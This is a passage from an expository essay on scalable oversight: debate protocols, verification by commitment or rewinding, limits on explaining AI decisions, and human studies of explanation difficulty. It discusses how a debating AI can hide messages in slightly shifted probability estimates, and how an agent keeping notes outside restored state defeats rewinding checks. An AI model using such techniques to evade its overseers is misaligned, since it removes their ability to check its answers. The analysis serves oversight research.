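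With ρ = 4 and five levels, ρ^d is 4⁵ = 1,024, far fewer than the 99⁵ (about 9.5 billion) leaves in the full tree of sub-claims. But a 99 per cent chance of catching Alice takes about 4,700 debates, each ending with a question to the judge. With two levels, it takes 72 debates. If the literature were split 50 to 49 at each of five levels, ρ^d would be 50⁵, or more than 300 million.

The factoring example also fits this pattern. The claim "No factor in the lower half and none in the upper half" has a sensitivity of only 2, but over 660 levels this compounds to 2⁶⁶⁰, about as much work as trying every candidate.

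Li and colleagues prove that no other protocol can do much better on the same tree, as long as its sensitivity is at least ρ at every step. They let the checker see the whole tree, get honest help from Bob and put m questions to the judge. No matter how the checker spreads these questions over the leaves, some set of answers determines the conclusion but is unlikely to contain any of the answers the checker asks about. If all the answers in that set were reversed, the conclusion would change, but the checker's probability of accepting would change by at most m/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and d = 5, a checker therefore needs at least 1,004 questions to be right 99 per cent of the time.

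The proof treats the judge as a black box and assumes that the questions at the leaves are all different, with no known connection between their answers. But real judgements are connected. For example, a reviewer who rejects one paper because its survey was badly designed will probably reject nine others that used the same survey. Li and colleagues accept that using such connections might beat the bound, but they doubt that the methods behind IP = PSPACE could be adapted, because someone would have to "read the code" of human judgement.

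Chen and colleagues study an extreme case of structure, in which the oracle's answers all lie on a polynomial of low degree. They show that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, a verifier can then check a long computation with a single question to the oracle. People's judgements do not lie on such a polynomial, but Chen and colleagues see the result as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn to predict.

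### Doing without the second debater

Debate assumes that one of two powerful AI systems is helping the judge, but an overseer who needs help may have no system to trust. Chen and colleagues therefore return to a single prover. Since no protocol can handle every computation, they require the computation to be *ε-robust*, meaning that its result stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong.

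One of their protocols works as follows.

1. The prover carries out the computation and records every question to the oracle and every answer.
2. It commits itself to this record by sending a short cryptographic fingerprint, after which it can't feasibly change any entry.
3. It convinces the verifier, by a method that needs no person, that the claimed result follows from the answers in the record.
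4. The verifier picks about 2/ε entries at random, has the prover reveal them, and puts the same questions to the oracle.

If the result is false, more than a fraction ε of the recorded answers must also be false, because robustness ensures that a smaller fraction of errors would not change the result. With ε = 0.1, a false result passes 20 random checks with probability at most 12 per cent, and 132 checks reduce this to below one in a million. These figures do not depend on the length of the record.

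Robustness and low sensitivity are closely related. Li and colleagues note that an ε-robust step has a sensitivity of at most about 1/ε. Their own condition is somewhat less strict, because Bob can choose where to look. If 66 of 99 papers are supporting, a verifier who checks one of the 99 at random finds a false answer with probability 17/99 (about 17 per cent), while Bob checks only among the 66 and finds one 26 per cent of the time.

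The fingerprint in step 2 does the same job as the locked boxes in the timetable protocol, and its security depends on an unproved assumption. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) question whether oversight should depend on such assumptions while AI systems are producing new mathematics. They cite a preprint from October 2026 that uses the claimed refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis to attack the problem that elliptic-curve cryptography relies on.

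Their alternative relies on the overseer being the one who runs the AI. The verifier saves the AI's state just after it has settled on its record, asks about one entry, then restores the saved state and asks about another. The AI answers each question with no memory of the others, so it can't adjust its answers to fit them. The protocol needs no cryptography, and its guarantee holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power.

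Guan and colleagues tested the method on pictures of handwritten digits. The oracle was a small classifier that takes only six pixels of a picture and outputs whether they suggest a given digit. It recognised the digit from six random pixels only 59.4 per cent of the time, so the computation took a majority vote over many different views of the same picture. The number of views ranged from 2⁸ (256) to 2²⁶ (about 67 million). For each number of views, the verifier queried the classifier a median of between 74 and 80 times, with a chance of accepting a false result of less than one in a trillion.

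The number of checks hardly changed because it depends only on ε, which was about 0.31 throughout. If 31 per cent of the answers have to be false for the result to be false, 77 checks are enough. The verifier's total computing time fell below the time needed to compute the vote directly only at about seven million views, and at the largest sizes the prover took about 60 times as long as direct computation. Here the classifier's answers were already stored in a table, so the method would compare much better if each view needed a person or a large model.

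The experiment confirms the arithmetic but provides little evidence about real oversight. Guan and colleagues selected 50 pictures for which the vote was robust, and acknowledge that the verifier could have estimated the result by sampling about as many views without a prover. A prover is useful when the computation does more with the answers than count them, or when later questions depend on earlier answers. The guarantee also fails if the AI can store notes somewhere that the verifier doesn't restore, so an agent with access to the internet or a shared disk would have to lose that access during questioning.

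### Right verdict, chosen evidence

These protocols are all designed to lead the judge to the right verdict. Holland and colleagues object that a debater who argues for the right verdict can still choose what else the judge learns, because several true arguments may win the same debate. For example, if the question is whether a contract contains a penalty clause, a debater could prove that it does by quoting either a clause about late payment or one that mentions the supplier's past breaches. Either quotation settles the question, but the second also makes the judge distrust the supplier.

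Holland and colleagues study how hidden messages can build up in the version of doubly efficient debate where Alice states probabilities. The judge accepts figures that are slightly off, so she can shift them up or down within the permitted error to send a message. Each round carries very little information, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Similarly, a coin that lands heads 50.1 per cent of the time looks fair over a hundred tosses but not over ten million. To counter this, Holland and colleagues have Bob also look for errors that persist in one direction over a series of rounds. This takes the judge more work, and it limits only the kind of message they studied.

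Their result shows that a transcript can carry extra information, but not that a human judge would notice it or be influenced by it. Zero knowledge would not remove the problem, because it restricts only what an honest prover reveals. Reading less does help, because a judge who reads 23 bits of a debate can't receive more than 23 bits of hidden message. But a judge who wants to understand the conclusion needs to read several pages of well-chosen evidence, which can hold a much longer hidden message.

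### Arguments that survive a few wrong steps

A person can check an argument with little effort if its conclusion would hold despite a few wrong steps. The rules of debate and rewinding don't remove this requirement when the judge is a black box.

Long arguments meet this requirement less often than their individual steps suggest. In the tree with 99 papers at each of five levels, the conclusion at every step stays the same even if 16 of the 99 answers are false. But reversing 17 answers at each level reverses the final conclusion, and that takes only 17⁵ wrong leaves out of 99⁵, about 1.4 million out of 9.5 billion, or fewer than one in 6,000. In an argument with two levels and the same margins, about 3 per cent of the leaves would have to be wrong to reverse the conclusion.

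Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for example by putting the same question to several people and taking the majority answer. This guards against occasional slips, but it doesn't help with an argument of 1,000 steps that are all necessary. If three people judge each step, two false answers about the same step are enough to produce a false conclusion. A random check is even less likely to find one of those 2 answers among 3,000 than to find one false step among the original 1,000. A separate argument for the same conclusion that does not use the doubtful step would help.

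By this standard, a mathematical proof is about as hard to check as an argument can be, because one bad line can ruin it. A sceptic could sample a few dozen lines of a 1,000-line proof, understand every one of them, and still have little reason to believe the theorem. This is manageable in mathematics because a computer can check every line. The case for evolution, by contrast, draws on fossils, anatomy, the distribution of species and DNA, and it would survive the loss of many individual findings. A sceptic would therefore learn a good deal about whether to accept it by having a few dozen randomly chosen findings examined.

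## What the theorems say about explaining an AI's decisions

Debate helps a judge decide whether an AI's answer is right. But if a bank's AI refuses someone a loan, that person may want to know how the system works or why it refused them. Two recent papers use description length to argue that a capable AI system cannot have an explanation that is both short and completely accurate. Their claim is true of some systems, but it mostly concerns explaining everything a system does, and a refused applicant usually needs much less.

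### Replacing the system with a simpler one

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats an AI system as a function f from inputs to outputs. An explanation is another function g that approximates f and is simple enough for people to follow. Its complexity K(g) is the length of the shortest program that computes it, and g counts as interpretable if K(g) is at most some threshold k. Two quantities describe the trade-off:

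- the *explanation error* ε_f(k) is the smallest error of any g with K(g) ≤ k,
- the *explanation complexity* κ_f(δ) is the smallest K(g) of any g whose error is at most δ.

The error can be the average distance between the outputs of f and g, or the largest distance on any input.

The central theorem is that if K(g) is less than K(f), then f and g differ on some input. If they agreed on every input, they would be the same function, so the same shortest program would compute both and K(g) would equal K(f). Rao's statement allows for an additive constant, but the proof works without one. Both this theorem and the companion result that κ_f(0) = K(f) follow from the definitions alone.

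People would want to know how often g is wrong, which the theorem doesn't show. Suppose a lender's AI uses 30 yes-or-no facts about each applicant, so there are 2³⁰ (about 1.07 billion) possible applications. The AI follows a one-sentence rule, except on 2²⁰ (1,048,576) applications scattered at random. Specifying these exceptions takes about 12 million bits, so K(f) is about 12 million. If g is the one-sentence rule, it is wrong on one possible application in 1,024. The theorem implies only that g is wrong on at least one application, and it would imply the same if g were wrong on half of them.

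Rao also shows that the largest error is at least the smallest distance between a correct output and an incorrect one. For yes-or-no decisions that distance is 1, and a single mistake in a billion is enough to reach the bound. The bound does not grow with K(f).

A theorem with more content concerns random functions of n yes-or-no variables, whose outputs come from coin tosses. Rao claims that for nearly all of them, every explanation of up to almost 2ⁿ bits is wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. This can't be right as stated, because a table that lists the outputs for 60 per cent of the inputs and answers "no" to the rest needs only about 0.6 × 2ⁿ bits and is wrong on about 20 per cent. The counting argument in the proof does work for explanations of up to about 0.18 × 2ⁿ bits. With 30 variables that is about 190 million bits, so no explanation a person could read would be right much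 more than three quarters of the time. But a random function has no regularities for an AI to learn, so it is a poor model of a trained system.

### Smooth functions and small neighbourhoods

Many systems produce a score instead of a yes or no. Suppose that the input is d numbers between 0 and 1, and that the score never changes by more than L times the distance between two inputs. Mathematicians call such a function *L-Lipschitz*. For these functions Rao proves that

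κ_f(δ) = O((L/δ)^d × log(L/δ)).

The explanation that achieves this is a table. It divides the space of inputs into equal cells, m along each side, and lists the score at the centre of each cell. No input is further than √d/(2m) from the centre of its cell, so the error is at most L√d/(2m). If L is 1 and the tolerated error is 0.1, two input variables need 8 cells per side, or 64 scores. Ten variables need 16 cells per side, or 16¹⁰ scores (about 1.1 trillion).

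A table of this size is always enough, but many functions need far less. For example, "take the average of the ten inputs" describes one of them perfectly. Rao also states a lower bound, that any explanation of at most k bits has a worst-case error of at least order L/2^(k/d). The averaging function is a counterexample, since a short program computes it with no error. The proof wrongly assumes that g is constant on each of a limited number of regions.

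A weaker claim holds for the worst smooth functions, whose explanations must grow exponentially in length with d. A function can have a small bump in every cell, pointing either up or down. Each pattern of ups and downs gives a different function, and an explanation with an error smaller than the bumps can fit only one of them. Most of these functions therefore need an explanation of about one bit per cell. An AI's function may be far from the worst case. Rao adds that if the inputs that occur in practice lie close to a surface of lower dimension, the exponent is that lower dimension, for example 10 instead of 1,000.

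A *local* explanation has to match f only near one input. It is never harder to give than a global one, because a global explanation also works locally. Rao makes the stronger claim that a local explanation within radius r needs only about log(Lr/δ) bits. The proof is sound if the neighbourhood is so small that f changes by less than δ inside it, since one number then describes f there. For larger neighbourhoods, the proof uses a program that looks up a different number for each part, but it doesn't count the bits needed to store those numbers. The proof therefore supports only explanations such as "everyone very similar to you scores 0.62, give or take 0.05", which are short and accurate but give the applicant no reason for the score.

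### The claim about regulation

Rao concludes that no regulatory framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can interpret, and negligible error in those explanations. Rao argues that once K(f) exceeds what people can take in, the error must grow until it is no longer negligible, but the bound behind this argument does not grow with K(f). The conclusion follows from the definitions if "negligible" means that the explanation is never wrong about any input, but it can fail if "negligible" means that mistakes are rare. If the lender had 60 facts per applicant and exceptions at the same rate, K(f) would exceed 10¹⁶ bits, yet the one-sentence rule would be wrong only once in 1,024 applications.

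Rao applies the result to Article 13 of the EU's AI Act, which he reads as requiring enough transparency for users to interpret a system's output. On this reading, the requirement may conflict with the demand for accuracy. But interpreting one output does not obviously require a substitute for the entire system. Rao's practical advice, which is better than the theorem behind it, is that regulators should specify how much error an explanation may contain, for which inputs and for what purpose.

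K(g) doesn't depend on the listener, so it is the same for the bank's auditor as for an applicant who has never heard of a credit score. Replacing it with K(g|L), where L is what the listener knows, would fix that. The two-line proof would still work, but the results would be very different. For an auditor who has a copy of the lender's program, K(f|L) is almost zero, so by this measure there is almost nothing left to explain. The auditor might still want the one-sentence rule, because finding it among 12 million bits of exceptions takes work that K doesn't measure.

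### Explanations as part of a code

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, bring the quality of the AI's answers into the trade-off. Let x be an input and y an output, such as the answer a user wanted. Their theorem is

−log Q(y|x) + b|e| + 2 log(b|e| + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c.

The terms are as follows:

- Q(y|x) is the probability that the AI produces y when given x. The *log-loss*, −log Q(y|x), is small when the AI is likely to give the wanted answer.
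- e is a *completely faithful explanation* of what the AI does with x. This means a text from which a fixed interpretation program can calculate the probability of every possible output, as precisely as anyone likes.
- |e| is the number of characters in e, and b is the largest number of bits that a character takes, which is 7 for plain English text.
- C(y|x) is conditional complexity in its older version, without self-delimiting programs.
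- c is a constant that does not depend on the AI, on x or on y.

The proof turns the explanation into part of a message that conveys y to someone who already has x:

1. The speaker sends e, with a marker for where it ends. This takes the second and third terms on the left.
2. The listener runs the interpretation program on e and obtains the AI's probabilities. Both parties can now construct the same code from them.
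3. The speaker sends the codeword for y, which takes about −log Q(y|x) bits.
4. The listener decodes y. No message that conveys y to someone with x can be shorter than C(y|x), so the total is at least that long, apart from the constant.

Suppose an AI recites a long poem whenever a user gives the title. The log-loss is close to zero, and C(y|x) is the information in the poem, so a completely faithful explanation must contain the poem in some form. But if the AI outputs the results of 10,000 fair coin tosses, the log-loss is 10,000 bits and accounts for all of C(y|x), so "It tosses a fair coin 10,000 times" is a completely faithful explanation. The inequality therefore requires a long explanation when the AI reliably produces something complicated that the input doesn't determine in any simple way.

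When averaged over the inputs and outputs in the AI's environment, the inequality rules out combining a complex environment, good performance, an interpretable explanation and complete faithfulness. Suzuki and Wang call this a "quadrilemma". The result accounts for interpretability only through length, because nobody can interpret a text too long to read. A model's weights and code together are a completely faithful explanation, but even a small model can have 16 billion bits of weights. A person reading 238 words a minute, day and night, takes in about 4 billion bits a year and would need four years to read them.

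Suzuki and Wang conclude that completely faithful explanations must be given up, because users want both good performance in a complex world and explanations they can read. They argue that researchers should explain the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for a given use, and that AI governance should assume explanations are always incomplete.

### How long must the explanation be?

C(y|x) is never more than the length of y plus a constant, because a program can contain y and print it. For a yes-or-no decision, the inequality therefore requires essentially nothing. Under Suzuki and Wang's definition, "The system refuses this application with probability 1" is a completely faithful explanation of the refusal because it gives the probability of every possible output, but it is no use to the applicant. A completely faithful explanation for a single input has to describe what the AI does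 with that input, but it doesn't have to give any reasons.

Longer outputs do require an explanation of some length, but a modest one. If C(y|x) is 10,000 bits and the log-loss is 500 bits, the explanation needs about 9,470 bits, ignoring the constant. At 7 bits a character, that is roughly 1,350 characters, or about 240 words. Readable prose carries about 1 bit a character, so it would need around 9,500 characters. An English output with 10,000 bits of information would itself be about 10,000 characters long, so a user who had time to read the output could also read the explanation.

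The inequality sets a high minimum length for an explanation of the whole system. If all 2³⁰ of the lender's decisions are treated as a single output, with the list of applications as the input, C(y|x) is about 12 million bits. If the AI gets every decision right, a completely faithful explanation needs at least 1.7 million characters, which would take 26 hours to read at 238 words a minute. An explanation that was right about 99.9 per cent of applications would fit in a sentence. Nearly all of the length is needed for the last 0.1 per cent, and the theorem does not cover explanations that are almost faithful. Suzuki and Wang list this as a limitation and suggest addressing it in future work.

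The listener appears in this theorem only in the constant c. The formula for c subtracts three times the length of the listener's interpretation program (a tighter step in the proof would reduce the factor to about one). If a listener knows the poem by heart, their interpretation program contains it, so the title alone explains what the AI does. The inequality still holds because c has fallen by more than the length of the poem. The difference between two listeners is part of the constant, as with the log stored in the machine.

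Suzuki and Wang answer several objections. One is that a long explanation might still be easy to read if it is regular, like "01" written a million times. They reply that a regular text always has a short equivalent, and the theorem rules out short ones. Another is that the log-loss might account for nearly all of C(y|x), as it does for the coin tosses. They prove that the gap between the two can be arbitrarily large, using an environment with one fixed, complicated output. This shows that the bound can matter, but not how much it matters for the tasks people give to AI systems. Nobody can calculate the gap, because C is uncomputable. They hypothesize that ordinary language is a complex environment, and cite as evidence that no program wrote acceptable text before large language models.

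They also acknowledge that the theorem ignores computing time. For example, "It gives the smallest prime factor of the input" is a short and completely faithful explanation of a factoring program, but a reader who uses it to predict the output for 2⁶⁷ − 1 must do up to 97 million divisions.

### The facts that settle one decision

For a single decision, a more useful measure is the number of facts needed to settle it. A *sufficient reason* for an output is a set of facts about the input that guarantees the output, whatever the other facts are. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a journal that uses an AI to reject papers. If the AI rejects every paper that has more than 10 pages and a font smaller than 11 points, those two facts are a sufficient reason for rejecting such a paper.

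Suppose a lender uses a simpler rule: approve anyone who has no recent default and has either a steady income or a guarantor. Ben has a recent default, no steady income and no guarantor, so the lender refuses him. The default alone is a sufficient reason for the refusal, and so is the lack of both a steady income and a guarantor. The second reason is *minimal* because neither of its two facts is sufficient alone, but the default is the *minimum* sufficient reason because it is only one fact.

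Knowing the smallest sufficient reason for the refusal may not be enough to help Ben get approved. If he clears the default and reapplies, the lender will still refuse him because he has neither an income nor a guarantor. He has to change at least two facts to be approved. A set of facts whose change would reverse the decision is called a *contrastive reason*, and it plays the same role as the sensitive sets in debate. Every sufficient reason shares at least one fact with every contrastive reason, since otherwise Ben could reverse the decision without changing any of the facts that were supposed to guarantee it.

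Sufficient reasons are a poor way to explain decisions made by adding up many small considerations. Suppose a system approves applicants with at least 50 of 99 factors in their favour, and one applicant has 66. Every sufficient reason then contains at least 50 facts. "Two thirds of the factors were in your favour" is much shorter and probably more helpful, but it is not a list of individual facts, so this measure excludes it.

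### Short reasons that are hard to find and check

Barceló and colleagues worked out how hard several such questions are to answer for three kinds of system. The first is a *free binary decision diagram*, a flowchart of yes-or-no questions that never repeats a question on any route. Decision trees are a special case. The second is a *perceptron*, which adds up weighted facts and compares the total with a threshold. The third is a neural network with several layers.

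| Question | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do these facts settle the output? | polynomial time | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Do some k facts or fewer settle it? | NP-complete | polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Would changing k facts or fewer reverse it? | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| How many ways of filling in the other facts give "yes"? | polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

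Σ₂ᵖ contains the problems that would be in NP if a machine could also get the answer to any NP question in one step. Theorists believe it is larger than NP. #P contains the problems of counting how many solutions an NP problem has.

Finding a minimum sufficient reason is easy for a perceptron because each fact contributes separately to the score. Suppose a system approves applicants who score at least 6, four favourable facts are worth 5, 3, 2 and 1 points, and an applicant has all four. The total is 11, so the applicant could lose 5 points and still be approved. Leaving the two least valuable facts out of the explanation risks only 3 points, but leaving out a third would risk at least 6. The two most valuable facts are therefore a minimum sufficient reason.

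In a neural network, the effect of one fact can depend on all the others. With 30 facts, checking whether five of them settle the output by trying every combination of the other 25 takes 2²⁵ runs, or about 34 million, which is feasible for a small network. With 100 facts, it takes 2⁹⁵ runs, which is infeasible. Probably no method is much faster for every network, because a network can compute any formula of propositional logic, and checking whether a "yes" is guaranteed without fixing any facts then means checking whether the formula is a tautology.

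So a sufficient reason can be hard to check as well as hard to find, unlike a factor of a large number, which is easy to check. If a claim that five facts settle a decision is false, an application with the same five facts and a different result is a short refutation, but a true claim may have no short proof unless NP = coNP. These are worst-case results, and the problems may be easier for trained networks. Barceló and colleagues don't claim that computational difficulty is the right definition of interpretability, which they regard as partly subjective.

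*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) describes work on *probabilistic* sufficient reasons, which only have to preserve the output with some probability, such as 95 per cent, when the other facts vary at random. These reasons can be much shorter than strict ones, but finding them can be harder. For a decision tree, a machine can quickly find a strict reason from which no fact can be removed, by starting with all the facts and dropping each one in turn if the rest still settle the output. The same task is NP-hard for probabilistic reasons, even for decision trees.

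A true fact can make the actual output less likely. Ana has a steady income, no guarantor and no default, so the lender approves her. If all eight combinations of facts are equally common, a random applicant has a 3 in 8 chance of approval, but a random applicant with no guarantor has only a 1 in 4 chance. Adding the fact that Ana has no guarantor makes the explanation worse, so a method that drops one fact at a time can stop too early.

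Bassan and colleagues prove that the problem becomes easier when the same set of facts has to work on average over all inputs. For decision trees, a machine can find such a set, from which no fact can be dropped, in polynomial time. The same is true for any model, including neural networks, if the average is over a fixed collection of data. This doesn't contradict Rao's result that local explanations are never harder than global ones, because the two papers define a global explanation differently. Rao's has to reproduce the system's outputs, while this one only names the facts that matter most. In the small lending rule, two applicants with the same default record get the same decision about 81 per cent of the time. The default record is therefore a good choice if the lender may name only one fact, but naming it doesn't explain what the rule is.

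### Three different requests

Ben could ask how the lender decides in general, why it refused him, or whether it was right to refuse him. The formal measures lead to different predictions for each question. In the table, f is the system, n is the number of facts about an applicant, and k is the number of those facts included in the reason.

| Measure | Explain the whole system | Explain this output | Justify this action |
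|---|---|---|---|
| Message length | Up to K(f) bits if exact, often far fewer if approximate, almost none for someone with the program | At most about log₂ n bits for each of the k facts | One bit for the verdict |
| Listener's computing time | Possibly very long for someone who has the program and wants a simple rule | Up to 2^(n−k) runs to check the reason by brute force | Whatever it takes to work out the verdict from what the listener knows |
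| Proof length | Defined only for a particular claim, such as "the simple rule is 99 per cent accurate" | Length of a proof that the k facts settle the output | Length of an argument from premises the listener accepts, infinite if there is none |
| Interactive checking | Can be cheap for a precise claim about a program the listener has, but need not reveal how the program works | Can be cheap even if the claim has no short proof, given a powerful enough prover | Requires debate if the premises rest on human judgement, at a cost that grows with the argument's sensitivity to error |

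The complexity of the whole system determines the length of the answer only for the first request. Rao's theorem applies to that request, and for yes-or-no decisions, Suzuki and Wang's inequality also has the most force there. Neither result gives any reason to expect a long answer to Ben's other two questions. A sufficient reason of five facts out of 30 takes at most 18 bits to name, however many parameters the network has. Finding those five facts may be very hard, but that difficulty falls mainly on the speaker.

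A proof about the whole system can still be shorter than running every case, as the compact proofs of small networks' accuracy were.

A justification may have nothing to do with how the system works. An AI that factors large numbers could be an enormous network that nobody understands, yet a single multiplication would justify its answer. Conversely, Ben can understand the small lending rule completely and still not accept that a recent default should outweigh everything else. If nothing he accepts implies that it should, no proof can lead him to conclude that the refusal was right, and explaining the rule again won't help.

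Because of this, a good answer to one request can be a bad answer to another. If the lender refuses everyone from a certain postcode, "you live there" is a sufficient reason for the refusal and probably an argument against it. The lender could also offer a respectable justification that played no part in the decision. Ben can test for this if he can find other applicants. Everyone who shares the facts in a sufficient reason gets the same result, so one approved applicant with a recent default would show that the default was not a sufficient reason for refusal.

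The default might also be a mistake in the file, like the student missing from the university's records. The recorded default would still be a sufficient reason for the refusal, because the system's decision depends only on the file. But the justification would fail, because one of its premises, that Ben defaulted, would be false.

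## Whether people's difficulty follows the measures

Naming five facts takes at most 18 bits, but the lender can't tell from that figure whether Ben can use them. Several groups of researchers have measured how well people cope with rules, explanations and solutions of different sizes. Most chose artificial topics so that no participant would start with an advantage.

### Amoebas and short formulas

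The psychologist Jacob Feldman tested description length directly in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (2000). He measured a concept's complexity by counting the variables, including repeats, in the shortest formula that defines it using "and", "or" and "not". "Large and round, or large and not round" shortens to "large", so its complexity is 1. "Large and round, or small and not round" has no shorter equivalent, so its complexity is 4.

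Participants saw amoebas that differed in three or four features with two possible values each, such as the size and shading of their nuclei. A screen showed every possible amoeba, sorted into members and non-members of a species. Participants studied it for 10 to 20 seconds and then classified the amoebas one at a time. Altogether, 215 people learned concepts of 41 types.

Accuracy fell as complexity rose, and people did better when Feldman had labelled the smaller group of amoebas as the species rather than the larger. Together, these two factors explained about half of the variation in accuracy. Description length predicts no difference between the two labellings, because a formula and its negation have the same complexity. An overseer might likewise find it easier to learn the few cases a system refuses than the many it approves, although either list determines the other.

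Feldman's complexities match people's difficulty less exactly than they seem to. For the six types of species with three features and four members, Feldman gives complexities of 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10. This matches the order of difficulty that Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins found in 1961, when the three middle types were about equally hard. But finding the shortest formula is intractable in general, so Feldman used approximate methods, which missed a shorter formula for one of the middle types. If the features are a, b and c, the four members of this type have no features, only b, only c, and both a and c. The formula "(not a and not c) or (not b and c)" picks out exactly these four and has only 4 variables, counting repeats. Description length therefore predicts that this type is as easy as the other one of complexity 4, but people found it harder.

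The hardest of the six types consists of the amoebas with an even number of the three features. That description is short in English, but writing it with only "and", "or" and "not" takes 10 variables. If the language also had a symbol for "one or the other but not both", 3 variables would be enough, and this type should be no harder than the middle three. The theory of K gives no reason to prefer either language, but people's mistakes fit the language without the extra symbol better.

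In *The logic of human learning*, a commentary on the study, Chater (2000) asked how far the result would extend beyond concepts of this kind. In *Categorization Under Complexity*, Fass and Feldman (2002) found that description length also accounted well for how people learn categories that vary along two dimensions, including very irregular ones.

### Rules about pairs

Kemp, Goodman and Tenenbaum applied the same idea to relations in *Learning and using relational theories* (2007). They count the symbols in the shortest set of rules that generates the facts. Each predicate, variable or constant counts as one symbol, and so does the end of each rule. Suppose that members 1 to 5 of a tribe defer to members 6, 7 and 8. Listing the 15 pairs takes 4 symbols each, or 60 in total. Stating that 6, 7 and 8 belong to a caste takes 9 symbols, and stating that everyone outside the caste defers to everyone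 in it takes 8, for a total of 17. Listing two exceptions, one pair added and one cancelled, takes 8 more.

Eighteen adults learned six sets of 15 letter pairs. Their learning times and their ratings of each set's complexity broadly followed the number of symbols needed to describe the set. The ratings add little to the learning times, because people gave them just after learning a set and may have been judging how long it had taken. One set paired each letter with every later one, which takes 30 symbols to describe. People found it easier than a version with some pairs reversed, which takes 52. A rival measure by the philosopher Nelson Goodman predicted that a set following a simple rule with two exceptions would be the hardest, but it wasn't. This is encouraging for a lender whose system follows a short rule with a few exceptions.

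In a second experiment, 15 adults saw triples with the pattern 221, 331, 441 and 551. They thought 778 was much more likely than 777 to belong to the same set, although the shortest rule that allows 778 also allows 777. People apparently assume that different symbols stand for different things, which the symbol count did not reflect.

Kemp and colleagues point out that the simplest theory for a learner depends on which predicates the learner already has, and these play the role of y in K(x|y). Like Feldman, they deliberately chose material to which prior knowledge hardly applied, so both studies support the claim that longer descriptions are harder for people who are new to a subject. Neither study tests whether someone who knows y finds x easier by the amount that K(x) − K(x|y) predicts, and an account of inferential distance depends on that difference.

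### Seconds per line, seconds per concept

In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) timed people as they used explanations. Participants read lists of rules that a machine-learning system had supposedly used to recommend meals or medicines to aliens, and answered questions about the recommendations. The researchers recruited 900 people online and kept 367. Most of those excluded had failed the practice questions. The table gives the estimated extra time for a correct answer, in seconds.

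| Change to the explanation | Meals | Medicines |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| One more item in each recommendation | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| One more new concept | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| Naming the new concepts instead of leaving them inside the rules | 7.9 | 13.0 |
| One more repetition of each condition | 0.9 | 1.9 |

Adding concepts and naming them had statistically significant effects for both meals and medicines. Length had significant effects for only one of them, and repetition had no significant effect.

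A new concept thus added about as much time as five or six extra lines, so a measure of inferential distance probably shouldn't count a concept the same as a step. However, part of the gap comes from the design, because participants needed every new concept to reach the answer but could skip lines that didn't apply. Response time seems to have depended more on how much participants had to work out than on how much text there was, which fits the time-bounded measures better than plain description length.

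Naming a concept slowed people down, whereas definitions can make formal proofs enormously shorter. But each named concept came up only twice in the rules, and every question concerned a different alien, so using the names had little chance to save as much effort as learning them took. An overseer who reads a description of a log's format and uses it for only two entries is in a similar position.

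No change to the explanation had a significant effect on accuracy, perhaps because the instructions put accuracy ahead of speed. But people were less accurate at deciding whether changing one fact would alter the verdict on a recommendation than at working out a recommendation themselves. Ben faces the harder kind of question when he asks what he would have to change.

There also seems to be a limit on how many facts people can use. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) cites a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, who found that people were most accurate with explanations of at most 8 concepts and proposed an upper limit of 32. A sufficient reason of five facts is within that limit, but one of 50 facts, for a system that adds up 99 factors, exceeds it. Most explanations for the image-recognition systems that the 2026 paper examined had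 8 concepts or fewer, so short reasons exist for some neural networks.

### Four grandmasters

AlphaZero became superhuman at chess by playing against itself, without learning from human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted concepts from it that appear new to human players, and chose positions that illustrate them. Four top grandmasters worked on these positions, and all got better at solving them.

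This is good evidence that people can learn a concept an AI system discovered first. But the four players were grandmasters, who already know a huge number of chess patterns, so a new concept may be easy for them to learn and much too hard for a beginner. Four players are also too few to estimate how much other strong players would gain. And a player who finds the right move more often may still be unable to justify it.

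### One judge for each step

In principle, a different judge could check each line of a formal proof. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes experiments from 2020 in which Saunders and colleagues tried something similar with people, showing each judge only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

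Even if each judge wrongly rejects only 1 sound step in 100, about 63 per cent of sound arguments with 100 steps will contain a step that somebody rejects, provided the judges' mistakes are independent. Proof length leaves out these errors because it is based on a checker who never makes mistakes.

The record for debate is better but mixed. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2022 study by Parrish and colleagues in which debates between people did not make time-limited human judges more accurate. Michael and colleagues (2023) compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge asks questions. Human judges did better with debate than with consultancy when the adviser had to defend the wrong answer half of the time. Zhang and colleagues add that many of the judges' errors under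 consultancy happened because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between language models trained only to be persuasive could still help non-expert human judges reach the right answer.

These results agree with the theory that a second prover helps a weak judge. But as Kirchner and colleagues note, the experiments mostly used questions about a fictional story, and the debaters supported their answers with verified quotations from the text. The debaters' main advantage was that they could read the story. Obfuscated arguments become a danger in a different situation, where an overseer has all the evidence but can't follow the reasoning.

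Other kinds of help have had mixed effects. Zhang and colleagues cite a study in which explanations from a language model made human fact-checkers faster but led them to accept convincing wrong answers. In another study, criticisms written by a model helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, which fits the idea behind debate.

### Forty-five seconds to check a solution

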